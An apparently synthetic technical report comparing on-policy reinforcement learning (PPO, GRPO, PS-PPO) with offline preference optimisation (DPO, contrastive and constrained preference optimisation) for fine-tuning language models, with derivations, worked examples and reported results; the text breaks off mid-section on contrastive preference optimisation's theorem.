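# On-policy reinforcement learning and offline constrained preference optimisation for fine-tuning language models

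## Two ways to train a language model on preferences

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two or more answers is better. This is usually one of the last stages of training and generally follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues point out two weaknesses of imitation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper on machine translation. The quality of the examples limits the quality of the model, and the training does not teach the model to avoid answers that are nearly right. Comparisons between good answers and slightly worse ones provide the information the model needs to learn this.

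Developers use such comparisons in two main ways. In on-policy reinforcement learning, they have the model write new responses during training, score them, and update the model to favour those that score well. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and when the scores derive from human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In offline preference optimisation, developers train the model on a fixed set of ranked responses, minimising a loss function much as in supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known offline method, and some later variants add a constraint that keeps the model close to the preferred responses. Both approaches start from the same objective, though they look very different in code.

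### From preferences to a shared objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a *policy*, written $\pi(y\mid x)$. Here, "policy" always means the model being trained. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken just after supervised fine-tuning. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred ($y_w$, for "win") and one labelled rejected ($y_l$, for "lose"). The labels may come from a person, another language model or an automatic quality metric.

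To turn labels into numbers, most work in the field relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give in *Safe RLHF*, each response has a numerical reward $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

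A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

A *reward model* $r_\phi$ is a separate network that developers fit to preference pairs by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, averaged over the data. This raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Once trained, it can score any response, including those no judge has compared.

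With a reward in hand, the obvious goal would be to maximise its average over the policy's responses. Taken alone, this goal invites over-optimisation: the score goes on rising while real quality does not, because the reward model is only an approximation. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

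The KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. In this objective, it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the policy, and it is zero only when the two models agree exactly. A larger coefficient $\beta$ penalises divergence from the reference model more heavily.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log\big(\pi / (\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$. The denominator is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. It does not sum to one, but dividing it by its own total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it a proper distribution. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution,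 minus $\log Z(x)$, on which the policy has no effect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A toy example shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the reward of A is higher by 1. The optimal policy writes A almost every time with $\beta = 0.1$, about 65% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, and only about 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 1$, it therefore still writes the worse response more often. The penalty is working as intended, but the result may not be what the person who labelled A as preferred wanted.

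### The DPO loss

The formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. PPO approaches the optimum by trial: the policy writes responses, a reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes many small updates. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, takes another route. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

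$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a preference pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and in the gap this term cancels. What remains is a probability of preference that contains no reward model at all. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choosing its parameters so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

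$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as the reward, and researchers call it the implicit reward. If training starts from the reference model, both log-ratios are zero at the first step and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. $\beta$ also controls how far the policy drifts from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy must shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, before the implied probability of preference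 reaches 0.73, compared with a factor of 2.7 when $\beta = 1$.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response loses probability faster. Lambert describes a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, in which this difference grew while the log-probability of the preferred responses drifted down.

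The shared derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if judges behave as the Bradley-Terry model describes. It does not prove that the two methods are interchangeable, as is sometimes thought, because training on finite data stops short of that optimum. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, note that there is no theoretical guarantee that a given fall in the DPO loss comes with a rise in expected reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence itself holds only when the reference model is good enough. Their objection starts from cases like the toy example with $\beta = 1$.

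### Who wrote the responses, and when?

In on-policy training, the current policy, or a copy of it only a few updates old, generates the responses in each training batch. The definition allows for a slightly old copy because PPO often makes several updates on one batch, with a correction for how the policy has changed since it generated the responses. In offline training, the responses can come from any source, but they all exist before training begins and no new ones are added.

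Semi-online training lies between these. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the range with $s$, the number of updates before the copy that writes responses next receives the latest parameters. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline at $s=\infty$, where the copy never changes and the developers can generate every response in advance. They ran the same DPO loss at both ends and at values of 5, 10 and 100 in between. On-policy and semi-online training therefore differ in degree, and a PPO run that reuses each batch many times is close to the boundary between them.

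The older term "off-policy" covers any learning from data that another policy produced. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a widely used tutorial, explains that off-policy algorithms often keep collecting new data as they learn. "Batch reinforcement learning" is also ambiguous about whether new data is collected, so the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the word "batch" and uses "offline" for learning from a fixed dataset with no further collection. This report uses "offline" in the same sense.

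"On-policy" is also used more loosely. In *Tülu 3*, a fully open recipe for fine-tuning language models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe 19,444 of their preference pairs as on-policy and 96,911 as off-policy. In each on-policy pair, one response came from the model that DPO was about to train and the other from a different model. The team collected all the pairs before DPO began and didn't replace the old responses as the policy changed, so by the definition above this was offline training on data that started close to the policy. The closeness helped, since in the team's comparison a mix that included such responses gave better average results than one without them.

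Whether a method is on-policy doesn't determine whether it uses a separate reward model. PPO is on-policy and uses one, while the original DPO is offline and does not, but the DPO loss works just as well on fresh responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual form of online DPO. At every step, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the policy is trained with the DPO loss on a preference pair made up of the highest and lowest scorers. This reward model is *live*, meaning that it scores the policy's new responses during training. Offline methods can also use a reward model to rank responses once, before training starts. On-policy training can do without a learned reward model if a program can check the answers, an approach Lanchantin and colleagues used for mathematics problems.

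| Set-up | Who wrote the responses, and when | What scores or ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| PPO in standard RLHF | The policy, now or a few updates ago | A live reward model |
| Online DPO | The policy, at every step | A live reward model or an answer checker |
| Semi-online DPO | A copy of the policy, refreshed every $s$ updates | A live reward model or an answer checker |
| DPO in *Tülu 3* | The starting model and various other models, before training | GPT-4o as judge, before training |
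| Contrastive preference optimisation | GPT-4, the starting model and human translators, before training | Two automatic quality models, plus human labels on about 1,000 pairs, before training |

A comparison of PPO with DPO on ready-made pairs changes the source of the responses, the form of the reward and the loss function at once, so a difference in the results does not show which change caused it. The form of the reward may matter in its own right. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) credits explicit reward models with learning general preferences that carry over to unfamiliar data and with smoothing out noisy labels. Experiments that hold the loss fixed and vary only the source of the responses, $s$, are better evidence about the value of fresh responses.

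### One abbreviation, several methods

The abbreviation CPO has two meanings in work on preference fine-tuning. It most often stands for contrastive preference optimisation, which Xu and colleagues introduced for translation in 2024. That method uses a DPO-like loss without a reference model and adds a likelihood term on the preferred responses. Since 2026, CPO has also stood for constrained preference optimisation, which Yang and colleagues proposed. Their method keeps the reference model and adds a margin to the DPO loss. Both methods are offline. The 2026 paper includes the older method among its baselines and relabels it "Contrastive-PO" to avoid confusion.

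Three further methods from 2024 are also abbreviated CPO. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) takes its training signal from a model's own tree search over reasoning steps. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) aims to make levels of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness adjustable. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) uses the abbreviation for a method that learns from texts and readers' numerical responses to them, rather than from pairs of answers.

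Constrained policy optimisation is the oldest method called "CPO" and the one most likely to mislead readers. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced this reinforcement learning algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization* and tested it on simulated robots. It maximises reward while keeping other quantities, such as a measure of unsafe movement, under set limits. Because it estimates each update from samples of the current policy, it is itself on-policy, and contrasting it with on-policy reinforcement learning makes no sense. Later sections write the names in full.

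### What "constraint" can mean

The same care is needed with the word *constraint*, which covers at least three requirements on a policy.

One kind of constraint keeps the policy close to the reference model. The KL term in the shared objective does this with a penalty, not a hard limit, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh any finite amount of drift. Limits on the size of a single update, such as the one in constrained policy optimisation, restrict how far the policy moves from its own previous version. Many small permitted steps can still carry it a long way from where it began.

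Both offline methods also require the policy to be faithful to the labelled preferences, but they define this differently. Contrastive preference optimisation requires the policy to stay near the distribution of the preferred responses, which reduces to the extra likelihood term. Constrained preference optimisation requires the policy to give the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues offer a soft version, which encourages this ordering, and a hard version, which requires a minimum margin. In the toy example with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy stays fairly close to the reference model and violates this ordering, because it still writes B more often than A. When the reference model ranks two responses wrongly, keeping the policy close to it makes the labelled preferences harder to satisfy.

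The remaining sense is a limit on a separate cost. Dai and colleagues train two models on two sets of labels, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, and then maximise reward subject to a ceiling on cost. Ideally the ceiling would bind every response the policy could write. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, the method limits the average cost instead, which leaves room for an occasional harmful response among many harmless ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the problem in a form that shows how this differs from the KL penalty, because both appear in it:

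$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\tau.$$

Here $c$ is the cost and $\tau$ is the ceiling. If the reference model already writes harmful text, staying near it does not help keep the cost within the ceiling. Ranking every labelled pair correctly does not help either if the labels record only which answer was more helpful.

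## How PPO trains against a live reward model

PPO takes two further steps between scoring a response and updating the model. It first deducts a penalty for drift from the reference model. It then compares the result with a forecast from a fourth network, the value model, so that the updates favour outputs that did better than forecast.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* on simulated robots and Atari games, where an agent takes many actions and collects rewards as it goes. For text, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the prompt plus the text so far is the situation in which the policy acts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) documents one such set-up in unusual detail, including what went wrong. The team trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, for about 900 updates.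 Each iteration began by sampling one response, of at most 1,024 tokens, to each of 64 prompts.

### From one score to a reward for every token

The reward model reads a finished response and returns a single number, $R(x,y)$. Ivison and colleagues credit that number to the last token and charge every token for drift:

$$r_t = -\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

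Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient from the shared objective. The logarithms add up over the response, so the total reward is the score minus $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio of the whole response.

Suppose a response scores 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the log-probability ratio is 10, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. The penalty is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, so the penalised reward is 1.5. If the response has 200 tokens, the penalty averages 0.0025 per token, and the score of 2.0 is added at the last token. A log ratio of 40 would cancel the score. The log ratio can be negative for a single response, which turns the penalty into a small bonus, but the average log ratio over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

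*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, says this per-token penalty is meant to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. Developers can also apply their own rules to the score. Ivison and colleagues replaced the score with a large negative number, such as −10, whenever a response hit the length limit before finishing.

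### The value model and the advantage

Whether a reward of 1.5 is good depends on the prompt. If nearly every response to an easy prompt earns 2, the policy should produce a response that earns 1.5 less often. PPO therefore uses the *advantage*, the amount by which the reward exceeds the prediction. The prediction comes from the *value model* $V$, also known as the critic, which predicts from a prompt and a partial response how much reward is still to come. In the simplest form, the advantage of a token is the reward collected from that token onwards, minus the prediction made just before it. If the value model predicted 0.5 for the prompt in the example, the first token has an advantage of $1.5 - 0.5 = +1$.

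This simple estimate is noisy, because everything that happens later in the response affects it. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which mixes real rewards with the value model's own later predictions:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x,y_{\le t}) - V(x,y_{<t}).$$

Each $\delta_t$ is the reward a token earns plus the forecast after it, minus the forecast before it. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, but Ivison and colleagues set it to 1, so it has no effect. With $\lambda = 1$ the sum reduces to the simple estimate, and with $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_t$ remains.

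They used $\lambda = 0.95$, a common choice. At this value, the surprise at the final token, where the score arrives, reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The training signal for the early part of a long response therefore comes almost entirely from the value model's forecasts, and it is poor if they are poor. This is one reason some recent versions of PPO adjust $\lambda$ to the length of the response.

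The value model learns alongside the policy by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The InstructGPT team and Ivison et al. both started it from a copy of the reward model, which could already tell good responses from bad ones to some extent. Other teams start it from the supervised fine-tuned model.

### The clipped update

With advantages in hand, the algorithm could raise the probability of each token in proportion to its advantage and throw the batch away. Fresh data is expensive, though, and Schulman and colleagues wanted several updates from each batch. The correction for how the policy has changed since it wrote them is a ratio:

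$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

$\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the tokens in the batch, $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy that generated the batch. Developers refresh it at every iteration, unlike the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which they usually leave unchanged for the whole run. (The appendix of Ivison and colleagues has $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in this denominator, apparently by mistake.) The clip function returns $\rho_t$ if it lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise the nearer limit. The clip range $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.

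If earlier updates on the same batch have raised the probability of the token with an advantage of +1 from 0.20 to 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. A small change in the parameters doesn't alter this value, so its gradient is zero and the token has no further influence on the update.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
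|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No gradient |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Probability rises |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Probability falls |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No gradient |

The two middle rows show why the formula takes a minimum instead of just clipping. In both, the probability has moved in the wrong direction, and the minimum keeps the unclipped term, whose gradient can reverse the move. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio past 1.2, but the ratio can still exceed that limit because all tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens also change this one's probability.

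On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. A clip range of 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip averaged 0.74. With neither the clip nor the penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended far below random.

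Language-model developers kept PPO's clip range of 0.2 but often dropped the repeated updates that made clipping necessary. In one of the more careful PPO experiments on language models, Ivison and colleagues found that several passes over each batch destabilised training, so they made a single update per batch. With a single update, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same model when the algorithm computes the gradient. Every ratio is therefore 1, apart from small numerical differences, and the policy clip, PPO's best-known feature, has no effect.

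### Four models in memory, and one slow step

A standard set-up holds four models at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides each training step into three phases. In the first, the policy generates responses. In the second, the other three models each make one forward pass over the finished text. In the third, the system updates the weights. It then copies the new policy into the separate software that generates text, so that the next batch is on-policy.

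PPO trains only the policy and the value model. As a rule of thumb, a model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen model needs about 2. With four models of 13 billion parameters each, the two in training take roughly 416 GB and the two frozen ones 52 GB, not counting working memory. The value model alone accounts for over 40% of the total, but it need not be as large as the policy. The InstructGPT team used only reward models of 6 billion parameters, partly to save compute and partly because training one of 175 billion could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for a value model.

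Generation takes most of the training time. The policy produces text one token at a time, with a forward pass for each, whereas the other models process a whole response in a single pass. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of the time, and Ivison and colleagues report more than 95% in their own runs. *OPPO* (2025) describes how the longest responses delay the rest of the step. A full PPO run took Ivison and colleagues about three days on a 256-chip TPU pod, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, while DPO on the same data took 9 hours.

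Generating responses to 512 prompts at once instead of 64, still with 64 per update, cut a run from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the average benchmark score from 61.7 to 61.1. A run with 256 prompts at once and four responses to each took 32 hours and scored 61.4. By the last updates on a large batch, the responses came from a slightly outdated policy. The first attempt also reused value estimates from the start of the batch, as most implementations do. This "severely destabilized training" because the value model did not converge fast enough, so the estimates had to be recomputed before every update.

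### GRPO: a group average instead of a value model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to do without the value model. Its case rests on memory and on accuracy: the value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it's hard to train one that is right at every token when only the last token receives a score. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the average score of the group serves as the forecast:

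$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

$R_i$ is the score of response $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If one of four responses is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token of the correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each token of the others has −0.58. The clipped objective is the same as in PPO. The KL penalty moves from the reward to a separate term in the loss, which keeps it out of the advantage calculation.

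DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question and raised its 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. It also tried retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses, because an old reward model may no longer be adequate once the policy has changed. Most PPO and GRPO runs keep the live reward model fixed throughout training.

The group average gives no signal about which response was better when all the responses score the same, because every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Attia and Fikri (2026) point out in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* that only the KL term then has a gradient. Training on a problem that the policy always or never solves therefore pulls the policy slightly back towards the reference model.

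This is common with right-or-wrong scores. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all the responses in a group of eight will be correct 43% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a group of 64. Larger groups help but require more generation, which is already the slow step. Another remedy is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO for mathematics problems and also drops the KL term.

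A learned reward model seldom gives exact ties, but near-ties cause a different problem. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. A difference that is probably noise in the reward model therefore moves the policy as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. PPO with a value model has neither problem in this form, because its forecast draws on other prompts and a single response can still score above or below it. However, PPO does need that forecast to be accurate.

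### Cheaper updates in PS-PPO

Without a value model, most of the compute in an update goes to running long responses forwards and backwards through the policy. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, reduce this compute by training on only the first part of each response. They reason that the outcome of a long solution is often decided well before it ends. To test this, they cut off one mathematics model's correct answers three-quarters of the way through and had the model finish each one 32 times. For 93% of these answers, at least 80% of the new endings were also correct.

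PS-PPO picks a random cutoff for each response and ignores every token after it. To avoid a bias towards early tokens, it gives more weight to tokens that are less likely to be kept, so a token with a 25% chance of being kept counts four times when it is. On average, the update is then the same as for the full responses, though individual updates are noisier. Despite its name, PS-PPO has no value model and computes advantages from a group of responses, as GRPO does.

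Hwang and Kim measured cost on two text-generation tasks with learned reward models:

| Model | Method | Total training time | Peak GPU memory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PS-PPO | 3.2 h | 42.8 GB | 6.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DAPO | 7.3 h | 73.8 GB | 7.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PS-PPO | 4.4 h | 45.7 GB | 7.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DAPO | 11.3 h | 77.9 GB | 8.13 |

PS-PPO used less than half the time and about 40% less memory, but its reward was slightly lower. On mathematics problems, its accuracy was about the same as DAPO's, and it used 15–17% less memory, a smaller saving. The mathematics runs took 4 to 5 hours on eight A100 GPUs (32 to 40 GPU-hours).

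PS-PPO does not speed up generation, and for the mathematics runs Hwang and Kim define training time as the update stage alone. If the total times in the table follow the same definition, the saving on a complete run is smaller. If they include generation, updates must have taken more than half of DAPO's time, a very different balance from the one Ivison and colleagues found. Hwang and Kim compared their method only with others that lack a value model, so the figures don't show how long PPO with one would have taken.

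### Reading a "PPO" baseline

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, ran GRPO and PPO on the same task and got very different results. They studied language models whose output passes through a safety classifier, which blocks responses it rates as probably harmful. Such classifiers err most often on borderline cases, so the training reward is highest for responses that the classifier rates as clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Clearly unsafe responses are rewarded because they are easy to block. Another language model then rated the harmfulness of the responses that the complete system let through, from 0 to 3.

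With Qwen2.5-7B and a reward based on the classifier alone, GRPO cut average harmfulness from 0.19 to 0.03. PPO cut it only to 0.16, a change that was not statistically significant, and helpfulness hardly moved under either method. Ball and Haupt report only one PPO configuration and one training run. They used the same learning rate as for GRPO, $2\times10^{-5}$, which is 20 times the rate Ivison and colleagues settled on for PPO. Higher rates are normal when training a small set of added weights, as Ball and Haupt did, but the experiment does not show whether another rate, a better value model or a longer run would have let PPO match GRPO. GRPO also had eight responses per prompt to compare, and the published PPO settings list no equivalent.

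*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that fill in software commands from requests in several languages. With the same rewards and training budget, GRPO produced a matching command 66.9% of the time and PPO 58.4%. The paper attributes the gap to PPO normalising advantages across the whole batch, which it says makes PPO sensitive to noisy rewards. This normalisation is optional, however, and Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) leave it out in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They also keep the value model's predictions within the range of possible rewards, train it on actual outcomes and adapt $\lambda$ to response length. On mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, their recipe matched or beat a group-based method while sampling one response per prompt. They agree that the standard recipes are often unstable, so weak PPO results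 probably hold for the configurations tested, but those results are weaker evidence against value models in general.

Whether GRPO or PPO performs better can depend on the version of PPO. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares GRPO with several versions across a range of batch sizes. In one setting of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO overtook one version of PPO as batches grew, matched another and still trailed a third at the largest batch size tested. In a second HalfCheetah setting, it outperformed all three from a batch size of 16, and in another it matched one and stayed behind the other two.

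Published implementations of PPO differ a good deal. Ivison and colleagues compared their own code with four others on eight design choices, including how to initialise the value model, whether to normalise rewards and whether to adapt the KL coefficient during training. Only one choice was the same in all five, the rescaling of advantages within each batch, which Qi and colleagues later dropped. Even in the InstructGPT paper, "PPO" appears in the names of two training methods. The "PPO" models train on the penalised reward alone, while the "PPO-ptx" models, which are the ones named InstructGPT, also continue to train on pretraining text.

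A PPO score in a results table is therefore evidence about one configuration. It is stronger evidence about the algorithm if the developers tuned PPO as thoroughly as the method they were proposing, gave both the same number of responses and repeated the runs. A loss for PPO is usually weaker evidence than a win, because poor settings can easily make PPO lose but are unlikely to make it win. Ivison and colleagues tested different settings for both PPO and DPO in pilot experiments before comparing them, and some of the PPO settings they rejected had made training collapse.

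## Contrastive preference optimisation

Contrastive preference optimisation trains one network on a fixed set of ranked translations. Unlike PPO, it does not sample during training or keep a reward, value or reference model in memory. Xu and colleagues developed it for ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters that had stopped gaining much from supervised fine-tuning.

### Why imitation was not enough

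Supervised fine-tuning treats a human translation as the right answer, so Xu and colleagues first checked how good the human translations were. They used FLORES-200, which has 2,009 sentences in each language, and had ALMA and GPT-4 translate between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Two quality-estimation models of about 10 billion parameters each, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then scored the human and machine translations by comparing each one only with the source text.

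KIWI-XXL rated ALMA's output above the human reference for 73% of translations into English, and XCOMET for 60%. For translations from English, the figures were 42% and 35%. GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry.

Part of the asymmetry probably comes from how FLORES-200 was built. Professionals translated English text into the other languages, so the English "reference" is really the original sentence. In the paper's example of a flawed reference, the English reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", while both models spell out that the CEP is Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. The English means that this was the fifth council under Martelly, then Haiti's president. The Chinese version says instead that Martelly was selected for the council five times. Both model outputs repeat this mistake, so they match the Chinese better than the reference does.

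Some reference translations are weak, and replacing them with the best available ones would raise the quality the model could reach. But it would not teach the model to avoid small errors. A translation that omits one detail shares most of its words with a complete one, so training on the complete version can also make the flawed one more likely.

### Ranked triplets

The training data therefore had to contain good translations and slightly worse ones. For each FLORES-200 sentence in each of the ten directions, Xu and colleagues collected three translations: the human reference, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA. They averaged each translation's two quality scores, labelled the highest-scoring translation preferred and the lowest rejected, and discarded the middle one. Many rejected translations were good, as intended. Depending on the language pair, 31–46% of the data came from ALMA, 35–44%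 from GPT-4 and 17–27% from the human references.

The team also added human judgements comparing Google Translate with GPT-4 on translation from English into German and Chinese. The paper's main text gives about 1,000 pairs, but its appendix lists 2,112 comparisons, of which 1,627 had a winner. Without these judgements, the average KIWI-XXL score was only 0.01 points higher for translation from English and 0.12 points higher for translation into English.

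Training consisted of one pass over about 22,000 pairs in batches of 128, or about 170 updates. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only added parameters, in this case 12 million, or about 0.1% of the model's size.

### Removing the reference model

The derivation starts from the DPO loss, which compares how far the policy has moved from the reference model on each response. Suppose the reference model were a uniform distribution $U$, giving every response the same probability. Its two terms would then be equal, and they would cancel in the difference:

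$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}} = \mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;U) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(z)\big],\qquad z=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The cancellation requires a reference model that gives every whole response the same probability, whatever its length. A model that picked each token uniformly at random would give longer responses less probability, so its terms would cancel only when the two responses were equally long. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum of negative numbers, one per token, a preferred response that is longer than the rejected one usually starts at a disadvantage under this loss.

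Removing the reference model also changes the loss at the start of training. DPO starts with the same loss on every pair, whereas the initial value of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}$ depends on how the policy already ranks each pair. Pairs that the policy ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little influence from the first update. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}$, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a gap between the two log-probabilities. Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer* documentation, for the most widely used public implementation, instead describes $\beta$ as controlling deviation from the reference model, which fits DPO but not this loss.

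### Does the theorem justify this?

Xu and colleagues support the substitution with a theorem. Let $\pi_w$ be an ideal policy that matches the distribution of preferred responses exactly. The theorem states that the DPO loss with $\pi_w$ as its reference model, plus a constant $C$, is never larger than the loss with the uniform reference:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;\pi_w)+C\;\le\;\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;U).$$

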